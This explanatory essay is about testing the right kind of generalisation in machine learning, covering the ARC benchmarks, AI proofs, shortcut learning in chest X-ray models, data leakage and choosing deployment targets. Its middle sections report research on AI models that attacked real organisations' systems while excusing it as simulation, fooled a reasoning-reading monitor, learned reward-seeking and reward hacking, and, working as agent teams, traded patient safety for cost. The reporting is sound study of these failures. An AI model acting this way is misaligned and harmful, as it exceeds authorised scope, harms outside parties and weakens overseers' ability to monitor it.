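Another approach is to give frontier models tasks that did not exist when developers trained them, as the ARC puzzle benchmarks do. The researcher François Chollet introduced the first in 2019, and the ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, now runs the series. The official test puzzles are private, but the foundation believes that developers had, deliberately or not, trained models on so many similar puzzles that the private ones in the first two versions were no longer new in kind. As evidence, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that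 Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, while working on a grid of numbers, referred to the colours that those numbers stand for in ARC puzzles, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours.

The third version consists of small games on a 64 × 64 grid. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The games use no words or numbers, only ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity. Developers can see 25 of the games, and the other 110 are private and use largely different mechanics. The designers considered two games probably too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished.

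The score for each level depends on how many actions the player needs:

level score = (human actions / model's actions)²

A model that finishes a level in twice as many actions as the human baseline scores 25% on it, and one that takes five times as many scores 4%. The official test stops a model at about five times the baseline, so any finished level earns at least about 4%. In March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.5% overall, so it must have finished at most about an eighth of the levels, counted by their weight in the score.

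By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). A model that finished every level would score 70.3% if it used about 19% more actions than the human baseline on each one.

What the model learned in training is the same in both setups, but a setup determines, among other things, what a model can remember between moves. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes a test of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the public games. The official setup discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and eventually dropped older actions as well. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the older material raised the score from 13.3% to 38.3%. Part of a low score can therefore come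 from forgetting caused by the setup rather than a failure to generalise.

An adapted setup can also contain human insight into particular games. In the foundation's trials, one such setup raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but left it at 0% on another. The official ranking therefore excludes specially prepared systems. A setup that only improves memory is a much smaller concern, since it would help with any long task.

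The rise from under 1% to 70.3% shows that a model can now work out the rules of private games it has not played before, so it cannot have memorised the individual games. It could still have trained on thousands of computer-generated games of the same general type, which would make the private games much closer to in-distribution for that model. The foundation tries to discount such preparation but cannot inspect a company's training data. A stronger test would use a kind of task that nobody had announced before the model finished training.

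### New proofs and unseen methods

Open problems are a different kind of evidence, because training data can't contain a solution that nobody has found. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns the limits of approximate solutions to optimisation problems. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

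The proof must be new, but it can be built from known parts. Another proof from OpenAI established that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, a theory of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. The expert committee that accepted it, in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), said that the earlier human work it rests on had not been properly credited. That suggests at least some recombination of known parts, over a very long chain of reasoning. Moshkovitz's description of the other proof suggests something beyond recombination, though there is no sharp line between a new construction and an unusual combination of old ones.

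Models have done less well on tests of machine-learning research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an evaluation in which the research group Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Two frontier models that had never seen the method ran experiments costing thousands of dollars. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%.

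Two other studies from 2026 support the same conclusion. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars of computing. The papers' original authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions. Prime Intellect gave newer models a research task without internet access. None produced a fundamentally new method, and the components that worked best resembled published ones.

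These results are compatible with the proofs. One difference is that a model can use a proof checker to find out whether a proof is correct, while experiments in machine learning are slow, expensive and often noisy. The ARC Prize Foundation argues that reasoning models do best where they have broad knowledge of a field and an exact way to check answers, and mathematics offers both.

The evidence also reaches the public in different ways. A correct proof settles a problem regardless of how many attempts failed or how many other problems the model could not solve, so it shows that success is possible but not how often it happens. Epoch AI chose its target before the models began, so its result counts as a fair trial, but it tested only one method. As with the three hospitals, that is a very small sample of the methods researchers might want to find.

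A test of this kind also stops measuring invention once the solution appears in a model's training data. Epoch AI tried two newer models whose training data already included the human method, and they did better than the first two but still did not fully match it. For the newer models, the task was to recall and apply a published idea, so a new test of invention would need a method that was not in their training data.

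## What fails when the wrong kind is assumed

A common failure in machine learning is to treat a test score that correctly measures one kind of generalisation as evidence of another kind. For example, a team might mistake a model's recall of a published method for invention.

Published cases prove that such failures happen, but they rarely show how often, because a failure is published only if someone notices it and writes it up. A case can show what the team assumed, how the mistake was found and which test would have caught it earlier.

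### X-ray models that recognised the hospital

A team that relies on an ID score at another hospital assumes that the change of domain won't reduce performance. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) tested this assumption with a network trained on images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center in Maryland. The network's AUC was 0.931 on new images from the same two hospitals, but 0.815 on images from a hospital network in Indiana.

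Pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai images (34.2%) than in the NIH images (1.2%). Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, regardless of how the lungs look, therefore gives an AUC of 0.861 on the combined data. About 91.5% of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai and 80% of the others came from the NIH, so this rule correctly ranks a random pair of images, one with pneumonia and one without, 73% of the time (0.915 × 0.80). In another 25% of pairs, both images come from the same hospital. These ties count as half correct, which brings the total to about 0.86.

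Networks can easily apply such a rule. Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify the hospital each image came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of images. They also built training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. When the rates were equal, the pneumonia network performed consistently in Indiana. When they differed tenfold, it scored higher on the training hospitals but not in Indiana.

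Testing on a held-out hospital exposes this problem. A cheaper check needs no new data. The team can calculate the AUC within each training hospital separately, where a rule based only on the hospital scores 0.5. (Not every drop at a new hospital comes from a shortcut. With the Epic sepsis model, much of the gap came from the definition of sepsis.)

The COVID-19 pandemic produced a more extreme version of this problem. Many researchers took X-rays of infected patients from one collection and those of other people from another, so almost any difference between the collections predicted the diagnosis. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks on such data. The networks had an AUC above 0.99 on held-out images from the same collections but below 0.8 on images from elsewhere. They relied partly on text markers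 in the images and on the position of patients' shoulders. DeGrave and colleagues also warned that an external test can miss a shortcut, as with the chest tubes.

In *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research*, Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) show another way to look for shortcuts. They trained networks on knee X-rays to predict whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. Knee anatomy should not indicate either, yet the AUC was 0.63 for refried beans and 0.73 for beer. The networks presumably picked up traces of the clinic, the equipment or the patient's background, which can correlate with diet. A team can run the same test on its own images. If a network can predict something with no medical connection to the image, the data contains shortcuts that could also inflate the score on the real task.

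### Test answers in the training data

Even an ID score can mislead if information about the test cases reaches the model during training. Near-copies are the simplest example of this data leakage. If a share s of the test cases has near-copies in the training data,

measured accuracy = s × accuracy on copies + (1 − s) × accuracy on new cases

If 30% of a test set is copied from the training data, a model that gets 98% of the copies and 70% of the new cases right will score 78.4%.

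In their survey *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) found reports of leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. Their running list later passed 600 papers in 30 fields. Some teams had not kept training and test data apart. Others had used inputs that stand in for the answer, or had tested on cases unlike the ones their scientific claim was about. The totals do not show how common leakage is, because they depend on which fields people checked and how many papers they checked.

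Kapoor and Narayanan's main example is the prediction of civil war. They re-examined four papers reporting that complex models, such as random forests, predict the outbreak of war far better than logistic regression, a decades-old method. They found leakage in all four. After they corrected the errors, the complex models did not perform substantively better.

One error came from how the researchers filled in missing data. They filled gaps in the training and test cases together, using information about whether a war had broken out. Suppose oil export figures are missing for many countries, and each gap is filled with a value typical of cases with the same outcome. The war cases might get values near 12% of national income and the peace cases values near 5%. A flexible model can then learn that a filled-in 12% means war. This clue is missing when forecasting next year, because nobody yet knows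 the outcomes needed to fill the gaps this way.

The researchers could have avoided the error by splitting the data first and fitting every later step on the training part alone. For a forecast, they should also test on years after the training period. Searching for copies helps, but Spiesberger and colleagues' results suggest that standard filters miss most reworded duplicates. Kapoor and Narayanan ask researchers to explain on a "model info sheet" why each type of leakage is absent.

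### Exercises connected to the real internet

A test can also mislead when its conditions differ from what its designers think. In September 2026, the AI company Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. All four happened during cybersecurity exercises built by one outside partner. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The prompts also did not specify which systems the models were allowed to attack.

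The models' behaviour exposed a second mismatch. Anthropic's pre-release tests had not led the company to expect misbehaviour this severe. None of them had included an exercise that mixed signs that it was simulated with signs that it was real and had no intended solution within the permitted scope.

In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models regularly referred to the real internet as a simulation. By September it had changed its view and saw two forms of misalignment: biased reasoning (interpreting evidence in ways that justify carrying on) and recklessness (pursuing a task even when this could cause harm).

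Part of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers reran a model from a chosen point and edited the information it saw. Clearer signs that its surroundings were real made Claude Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not meaningfully change its actions, although they should have stopped it if it had simply been mistaken about this. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model that saw single pieces of evidence, without the earlier history, were much more likely to recognise a real system.

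Of the other three models, Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but treated it as part of the exercise. It went ahead much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. An internal research model concluded that it was inside a replica of the entire internet, then later identified the error and stopped. That may have been luck, since it usually continued in reruns. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 never described its surroundings as simulated, though it treated its targets as part of the exercise.

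In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's reinforcement learning episodes, the model excused reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour on the grounds that its surroundings were simulated. This became less common as training went on. The assumption resembles a spurious correlation. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, so a model that assumes it is in one whenever it is unsure will often be right in training. Anthropic raises this as a possible cause but found no single root cause.

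Anthropic has since added the missing kind of exercise to its tests. In a simulated version, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was a simulation, so it is hard to tell how they would behave on real systems. A safe test of this failure has to be a simulation, and it is less informative when models can easily recognise it as one.

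One of Anthropic's monitoring systems had a related weakness. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when its input included the model's reasoning, which kept describing the environment as simulated. Without the reasoning, it flagged about 50%. A team that relies on such a monitor should test it on transcripts in which the model's stated reasons are wrong.

The incidents also show why a case is weak evidence of how often a behaviour occurs. In July, Anthropic reported three incidents involving six of 141,006 test runs, or about 1 in 23,500. A later search of roughly 481 million transcripts, many from other kinds of work, found the four known incidents, which involved seven runs, or about 1 in 69 million, and nothing else as severe. In the simulated version designed to provoke the behaviour, the rate for Mythos 5 was 82%. None of these figures is the rate in ordinary use, because nobody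 knows how often a deployed model faces an impossible task with unclear limits.

Comparing the incidents with one another is just as risky. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* quotes Anthropic's July warning that the incidents were "not part of a controlled, experimental comparison". At that point, only the most recent of the three showed a model recognising a real target and stopping unprompted. Reruns later suggested that luck had played a part in this difference, which could easily have been taken as a sign of progress.

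### Teams less cautious than their members

Developers usually test a model's behaviour by giving one copy a task. If they then deploy several copies as a team, they may assume the team will be as careful as its members. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one project manager and eight programmers. All the agents in a team ran on the same Claude model.

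In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. Under the instructions, it had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% meant treating at least 27 people, at an average cost of at least $1,445. A program that stayed within the budget could treat only 14 people and would miss at least half the cases, so the agents had to choose which goal to favour.

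Teams tended to prioritise cost. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. The order changed on a second task, in which the agents built a news recommender that had to balance misinformation against page views. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap there, 3 points, while the other four had gaps of 12 to 17. A team that behaves well on one task may therefore behave badly on another.

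Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each member of a group leaves a shared problem to the others. Each programmer on a team handled one module. Teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, to discover that it missed sick patients, or to try to fix the problem once they had discovered it.

To test this explanation, the researchers estimated how many more cases each arrangement caught than the ordinary team. They then adjusted for whether any agent had tested the whole program, found harm and attempted a fix. The table gives the differences in percentage points.

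| Arrangement | Gain over ordinary team | Gain after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 | 4 |
| Team with a group chat | 13 | 3 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 | 6 |
| Team with a safety document | 15 | 14 |
| Team with both lead and document | 32 | 12 |

The safety lead was a programmer responsible for the whole system and allowed to change any part of it. The project manager wrote the document, which set out safety requirements for the whole system. Only the combination reliably brought teams back to the single-agent range on the sepsis task. The group chat's gain was not statistically significant, and having agents review one another's work did not reliably help.

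The adjustment removes most of the single agent's advantage, as expected if diffusion of responsibility is the cause. This alone doesn't prove that explanation, because the researchers did not control which runs included testing and fixing, and the model that labelled these behaviours knew how each run had turned out. The safety lead is better evidence, since the researchers assigned that role themselves. The document seems to work differently, by making agents more cautious within their own modules. On the recommender task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

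Developers often want an agent to stay within its assigned module, and agents that exceed their instructions can also do damage. The study covers only Claude models, and both programming tasks forced a choice between safety and another goal. Still, revealing the gap required testing the team's finished product and comparing it with a single agent's work on the same task. Testing one agent or checking each module would have missed it.

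### Unwanted habits from varied training

Varied training helps models recombine what they know, but it may also reinforce unintended habits. One is *reward-seeking*, in which a model reasons about what training will reward and acts on that instead of simply doing the task. *Physics of RL*, a post presenting a toy model of reinforcement learning, explains how variety could favour reward-seeking.

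In the toy model, each attempt at a task either involves reward-seeking or does not. Training makes the more successful kind more common, and the model being trained gets better at whichever kind it practises. Both the habit and the skills can carry over to other environments. Within one environment, reward-seeking can become dominant if it starts with an advantage and ordinary methods improve slowly, or if the model being trained gets better at it unusually fast.

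A simpler version with invented numbers shows why variety matters. Suppose 1% of attempts are reward-seeking at first. These attempts succeed 60% of the time and the others 50%, and each round of training multiplies the odds of reward-seeking by 60/50, or 1.2. After ten rounds on a task, the model has learned a task-specific method that works equally well, so the advantage disappears. In thirty rounds on one task, reward-seeking grows only during the first ten and reaches about 6% of attempts. Suppose instead that the model spends ten rounds on each of three tasks. If reward-seeking carries over fully to each new task and the task-specific methods do not carry over at all, reward-seeking grows for all thirty rounds and reaches about 71% of attempts.

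In the post's model, the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more variety it needs to win. The result depends on reward-seeking giving an advantage on average and carrying over at least as well as task-specific skill. The post describes several of its assumptions as unrealistic, including the assumption that ordinary improvement at a task does nothing for reward-seeking attempts. The argument also applies to more than bad habits. A commenter points out that arithmetic, which is not reward-seeking, also generalises well.

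Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, develops a more formal account. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers tested the framework on actual training runs. They also derive from it a theoretical prediction that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

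Experiments on reward-seeking have so far given mixed results. In July 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported a test on versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers another, and later versions sided more with the grader. The blogger vigji tried to replicate the result on Olmo 3 and found no such effect (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, 2026). Both experiments compared stages of training rather than narrow and varied training, so neither tests the prediction about variety.

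An Anthropic experiment gives clearer evidence that bad behaviour learned in training can carry over to a new setting. The researchers trained a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 in environments that encourage *reward hacking*, or scoring well by exploiting flaws in the grading. They then gave it a simulated exercise that it could not complete honestly. The variant attacked an outside service in 38% of runs, while none of the eight other models tested did.

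Helpful habits can spread too. Anthropic took a version of Mythos 5 from midway through training and trained it further on a wider set of environments designed to teach appropriate limits. In some of these, the model earned reward only by accepting that it could not complete the task. On a scale from 1 (best) to 10, its average score for biased reasoning in new scenarios was about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. The behaviour that environments reward therefore matters, as well as their variety.

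Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, looked for unintended goals in agents trained on more than 100 sequences of tasks. They tested these agents in over 250 environments outside the training distribution.

To test the prediction about variety, a team could train copies of one model on few or many environments with the same total compute, then test them in new environments where the grader would reward a different action from the one the user asked for. More samples from the training environments would be a poor test, because the rewarded action there is usually the one the user asked for. *Physics of RL* recommends starting with simple experimental models in which researchers can measure, and perhaps set, the advantage of reward-seeking and how well it carries over.

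## How to choose the target for a project

Most of these failures began with the wrong kind of test, so a team should decide which kind of generalisation it needs before it collects data or compares models. Broad data, invariant training, composition and local validation each depend on an assumption about how the data in deployment will differ from the training data. The team can usually tell which assumption is plausible by asking a few questions about where the model will be used.

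### Write down where the system will work

Developers of self-driving cars start with the *operational design domain* (ODD), the conditions in which they intend the system to work. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), a glossary entry from the British standards body, mentions limits on environment, geography and time of day, as well as features that a road must have or lack. One car's ODD might be dry motorways in daylight. Under ISO's (2023) standard for describing ODDs, only a car at level 5, the highest level of automation, has an unlimited one.

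BSI (2023) also defines the *target operational domain*, the real conditions that the system may encounter once deployed. These can fall outside the ODD. For example, a car designed for dry roads will eventually encounter rain. A team needs both descriptions because the system has to recognise cases outside the ODD and hand them to a person.

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) proposes extending operational design domains (ODDs) to AI systems in general, with a separate risk assessment for each intended use. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) adds that the domain is part of any claim about performance. For example, "the detector is 95% accurate" is incomplete until the team names the users, places and conditions the figure applies to.

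The description will be rough for a learned model. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) observes that engineers often turn to machine learning because they cannot fully specify the operating conditions, and that boundaries drawn for the whole system may not match boundaries in the data. For example, "at night" is a clear condition to a warehouse manager, but a floodlit photograph taken at midnight may look more like daytime than one taken in a dark corner at noon. A page that lists the places, period, equipment, users and exclusions is still enough to start with.

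The target should also include which answers the system has to give. In *Standing on Open Shoulders*, Fergus (2026) fine-tuned an open wildlife classifier for Britain. With fine-grained labels, such as red versus grey squirrel, the tuned model classified 88.8% of images correctly, compared with 56.5% for a general European model. With coarser labels, the general model scored 91.4%, slightly above the tuned one. A project that only needs to identify squirrels, not their species, may not need local training.

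### Six questions, in order

1. *Which factors can differ from the training data?* The team lists places, periods, equipment, groups and task lengths, and notes whether each will bring new values, new proportions or new combinations of familiar values.

2. *Can the team sample cases from the place of use, with or without labels?* Yuan (2024), in *Toward real‐world deployment of machine learning for health care*, distinguishes sites with no data, sites with ample data and sites where data arrives gradually. Unlabelled cases show how the inputs have changed, but measuring accuracy takes labels. Modest local data can be very useful. Yang, Soltan and Clifton (2022), in *Machine learning generalizability across healthcare settings*, moved COVID-19 screening models between four NHS hospital trusts. At one trust, unchanged models caught 67% of cases on average, although their makers had aimed for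 85%. Resetting the threshold locally raised this to 79%, and fine-tuning raised it to 80%.

3. *Can the rule linking input to answer change?* If so, the team needs fresh labels, or has to put the current rule into the input. People who know the process can often answer this better than a statistical test, because unlabelled data cannot reveal a concept shift.

4. *Do the combinations outnumber what the team can collect?* With N factors of k values each, there are k^N combinations, but covering every value takes only about k × N changes, as Gao, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Data Collection for Robotic Manipulation via Compositional Generalization*, point out. Five factors with six values each give 7,776 combinations but only 30 values.

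5. *What would failure on the worst group cost?* If a failure would be unacceptable however rare the group, the team should set a minimum accuracy for that group before training.

6. *Can the team update the model after release?* A model on a server can get a new threshold next week. A model in a sealed device has to cope for years with whatever it meets, so it needs either a broader target or a narrower ODD.

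### From answers to a target

| Pattern of answers | Primary target | Test split | Training | Choosing a model | Check after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The team can sample labelled cases from all places of use, and little will change | ID performance on broad data | random cases from use, with near-copies kept together | plain training on data that covers the use, reweighted if proportions differ | random validation split | label a small random sample regularly |
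| Nobody can sample the new sites or periods yet, and the rule is stable | new domains | whole sites, or the latest period | plain training on many sites; invariance methods if sites are plentiful and the team suspects a shortcut | other held-out sites | measure accuracy at each site as it opens |
| Known sites can supply labels, or the rule differs between sites | local performance | later cases from each site | a shared model, then a local threshold or fine-tuning | earlier cases from the same site | repeat the local test and update |
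| The parts are familiar, but their combinations are too many to collect | new combinations or longer tasks | held-out combinations and held-out lengths | every part in varied combinations, with practice on whole tasks | random split, or other held-out combinations if the team knows what kind to expect | record which new combinations fail |
| Familiar groups change in proportion, and failure on one is very costly | worst-group accuracy | separate scores for each group | more data or weight for weak groups | worst-group validation accuracy | track errors by group |
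| The rule can change, and the team can get neither local labels nor updates | none until the team narrows the ODD | no split of old data is enough | wait for labels, or restrict the task | none | send excluded cases to a person |

Many projects match two rows. A rule that can change takes priority, because old data cannot show what the new answers will be. Otherwise the team can estimate the damage from each shift:

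expected cost = share of cases affected × extra error rate × cost of an error

The shift with the highest cost sets the primary target. Once the team has designed the test, a GenBench evaluation card can record it.

### A parcel-damage detector

Suppose a company has a model that flags damaged parcels. It trained the model on photographs from three warehouses and will use it in ten. Packaging changes every season, and the budget covers 10,000 more labelled images. All figures in this example are illustrative.

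The seven new warehouses have different lighting and cameras. They have not opened yet, so the team cannot sample them, but partner firms will let it take photographs at 20 other warehouses. The definition of damage is the same everywhere, and the company can update the model each season. *Literature Review* (2023), a survey of computer vision in logistics, mentions deformation, rupture and moisture as types of damage. Twenty packaging designs, four conditions (intact, crushed, torn and wet) and six kinds of lighting make 480 combinations. At 50 images each, that would be 24,000 images, more than twice the budget.

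New packaging can require a model to generalise to new combinations or to a new domain. If the team photographs a new design intact before the season starts, a crushed parcel of that design is a new combination of familiar parts. If the design uses a material that appears nowhere in the training data, it is closer to a new domain, and training on other combinations may not help.

Say that the new warehouses will handle 70% of parcels and that new packaging will make up 20% of parcels everywhere. If the two difficulties simply add up,

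average error = error on familiar cases + 0.7 × extra error at new warehouses + 0.2 × extra error on new packaging

The table shows what the team might expect from each way of spending the budget, in percentage points.

| Source of the 10,000 images | Familiar cases | Extra at new warehouses | Extra on new packaging | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new images | 4 | 8 | 15 | 12.6 |
| The same three warehouses | 3 | 8 | 15 | 11.6 |
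| 20 partner warehouses, 500 images each | 4 | 3 | 15 | 9.1 |
| Combinations of packaging and damage | 4 | 8 | 5 | 10.6 |

Here the partner warehouses are the best use of the money, so new domains become the primary target. If new packaging made up more than 35% of parcels, collecting combinations would be better.

Real experiments support the assumption that more images from the same places add little. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018) trained animal classifiers on photographs from ten camera locations. Accuracy at new locations was 80.6% with a quarter of the images from each training location, 83.0% with half and 83.4% with all of them. In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), robots learned household tasks from human demonstrations. Their performance in new places depended mainly on how many environments and objects the training covered, and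 it levelled off at about 50 demonstrations per environment-object pair. *HubEgo-100K* (2026) describes a robot study in which performance in unseen homes generally improved as the number of training locations rose from 3 to 104, with the number of samples held fixed. None of these studies involved parcels, so the company should test the assumption with a small pilot before spending the whole budget.

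New sites can also introduce a shortcut. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) added a second hospital's X-rays to the training data and tested on both hospitals. Worst-group accuracy fell in 43% of settings, and in 51% when the total amount of data stayed the same. As in the pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues, disease rates differed between hospitals, so the model could use the hospital to predict disease. The parcel team should therefore collect the same share of damaged parcels at every partner warehouse. Compton and colleagues also found that balancing doesn't always fix the problem, so the team still needs separate scores for damaged and intact parcels at each site.

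The team could use 12 of the 20 partner warehouses for training, three for choosing between versions and five for the final test. If accuracy varies between warehouses with a standard deviation of 4 points, testing on five warehouses gives a margin of error of about 5 points. As a second test, the team can exclude damaged examples of a few packaging designs from training but include intact examples of the same designs.

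### With 200 labels from each new warehouse

Now suppose the seven warehouses are open and each can supply 200 labelled images, which uses 1,400 images of the budget and leaves 8,600. Suppose also that these local labels alone cut the extra error at new warehouses from 8 points to 3, or to 2 if the team also uses images from partner warehouses. With the other figures unchanged, the average error is 8.1% if the remaining images come from the original three warehouses, 8.4% if they come from partners and 7.1% if they cover combinations of packaging and damage. The ranking has changed because the local labels already remove most of the extra error that the partner images would have removed.

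Local performance is now the primary target, and new combinations are the main check. Gao and colleagues suggest ways to choose the combinations, including a "stair" plan that changes one factor at a time in rotation, for example from a crushed carton to a crushed envelope, then to a torn envelope and then a torn bag. In tests of new combinations, a robot trained on data from a plan of this type succeeded in 59 of 90 settings, compared with 22 for the same amount of data without deliberate variation. Without earlier data from other robot tasks, the figure dropped to 28, so the parcel team should start from a pretrained model.

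A project can also collect more data on the factors its model tends to ignore. In *Scale Up Strategically*, Qi, Ye and colleagues (2026) found that robots followed the colour named in an instruction more reliably than the verb or the size. Shifting a fixed budget towards neglected factors matched or beat other plans in most settings, sometimes with half the data. In one test of verbs and sizes, however, random collection scored 68% and the targeted plan 51%. The more cautious method in *Guiding Data Collection via Factored Scaling Curves* (2025) estimates how quickly performance improves with data on each factor before allocating the rest of the budget.

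If 5% of parcels are damaged, a random sample of 200 local images will include about ten damaged ones, and an estimate that the model catches 80% of damage would have a margin of error of about 25 percentage points. The team would do better to inspect parcels until it has 100 damaged and 100 intact ones, then use the earlier half for tuning and the later half for testing. With 50 damaged parcels in the test, the margin is about 11 points, which is small enough to detect a serious failure. The team must still set the threshold to reflect the true 5% rate.

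Fine-tuning on so few images can make a model worse. Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, adapted a general wildlife model to individual cameras and tested it on each camera's later images. Average accuracy over 20 cameras was 75.8% without fine-tuning, 53.2% with ordinary fine-tuning, and 82.2% with a method that updated only a small part of the network and allowed for rare species. The parcel team should first reset the threshold, then try light fine-tuning, and keep the tuned model only if it does better than the unchanged one on later parcels.

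It should also look at each type of damage separately. In *Persistent Cross-Institutional Domain Shift in Narrow-Band Imaging Classification of Colorectal Lesions*, a model trained for one hospital was better than a model from elsewhere at recognising three classes, but worse at recognising two clinically important ones. After release, staff should regularly inspect a random sample of parcels, including ones the model passed as intact, because they will never find the damage it missed if they inspect only flagged parcels.

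### An agent for longer tasks

A language-model agent that handles office work needs a different target. Suppose it can use eight tools, such as email, a calendar and an invoice database. Its training tasks take up to 14 tool calls, but users will ask for tasks that take 25 or more. The tools are familiar and behave consistently, but there are 32,768 possible sequences of five calls. The primary target should therefore be new combinations of tools and longer tasks.

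*CrossEnv* (2026) uses a test of this kind. It trains agents on workflows of at most 14 calls, then tests them on workflows of 16 to 18 and 24 to 28 calls, and separately on combinations of familiar environments that never occurred together in training. Training improved success on unseen combinations for all three model sizes. On longer workflows, the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters kept improving through successive training stages, but the 1.7-billion-parameter model got worse late in training.

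The office team should test short and long inputs, each with familiar and new combinations, which makes four test sets. Otherwise it won't know whether length or combination caused a failure. In Zhang and colleagues' 64-fold length test, for instance, the number of planted passages also rose from two to eight.

Errors accumulate over successive calls, so the team should expect some decline with length. At 99% accuracy per call, independent errors alone would lower success from 87% on 14-call tasks to 75% on 28-call tasks. If the agent completes only 50% of the 28-call tasks, the extra length has caused another problem, such as losing track of earlier results.

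The team should include some long tasks in training, as *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) recommends. If it does not know where customers will use the agent, it can choose practice environments with more information to process and harder planning. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) found that these transferred best and that realism mattered less. For example, Sokoban, a simple box-pushing puzzle, prepared agents for a simulated science laboratory better than a more realistic household simulator did.

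The team could add two checks for what the main test leaves out. A random sample of real requests would show whether ordinary short tasks still work, and tasks in which a mistake would delete records or send money would test for the most harmful failures. After release, the team can log the tools and number of calls in each failed task and add new kinds of failure to the test.

### What a wrong or overbroad target costs

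Aiming for a system that works everywhere can lower accuracy where it is actually used. Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts*, divided a fixed number of coloured, rotated digits among 3 to 17 training environments. With a weak penalty for features that differed between environments, accuracy in a new environment rose from 51%, about chance, with three training environments to 72% with nine, then fell to 69% with 17. With a penalty 500 times as strong, accuracy peaked at 68% and ended at 60%. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the decline to the loss of features that are useful in only some environments. Each environment also supplied fewer examples as the number of environments grew, which may explain part of the decline. The experiment used toy data and did not include plain training, so the size of the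 loss may not carry over to real projects.

A broader target also takes more data. For one robot task, *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* reports a score of 0.93 out of 1 in new places after training on 32 pairings of environment and object. The fitted curve predicts that a score of 0.99 would take 1,191 pairings, which at 50 demonstrations each means about 60,000 demonstrations instead of 1,600. This forecast is untested, but it suggests how much data the last small gains can take. If all the company's parcels travel on indoor conveyor belts, photographs of parcels on doorsteps use up budget that could have improved the detector.

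A target that is too broad also leads to false confidence, because no test can cover it. Test results from five partner warehouses give some evidence of how a detector will perform in similar warehouses, but almost none of how it will perform on doorsteps. If the company advertises the detector for "any parcel, anywhere", customers may skip the local test that would have found the problem. A target that is too narrow is risky too, because a detector tuned to three warehouses can perform very well in them and then fail when a fourth opens.

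### One primary target, with one or two checks

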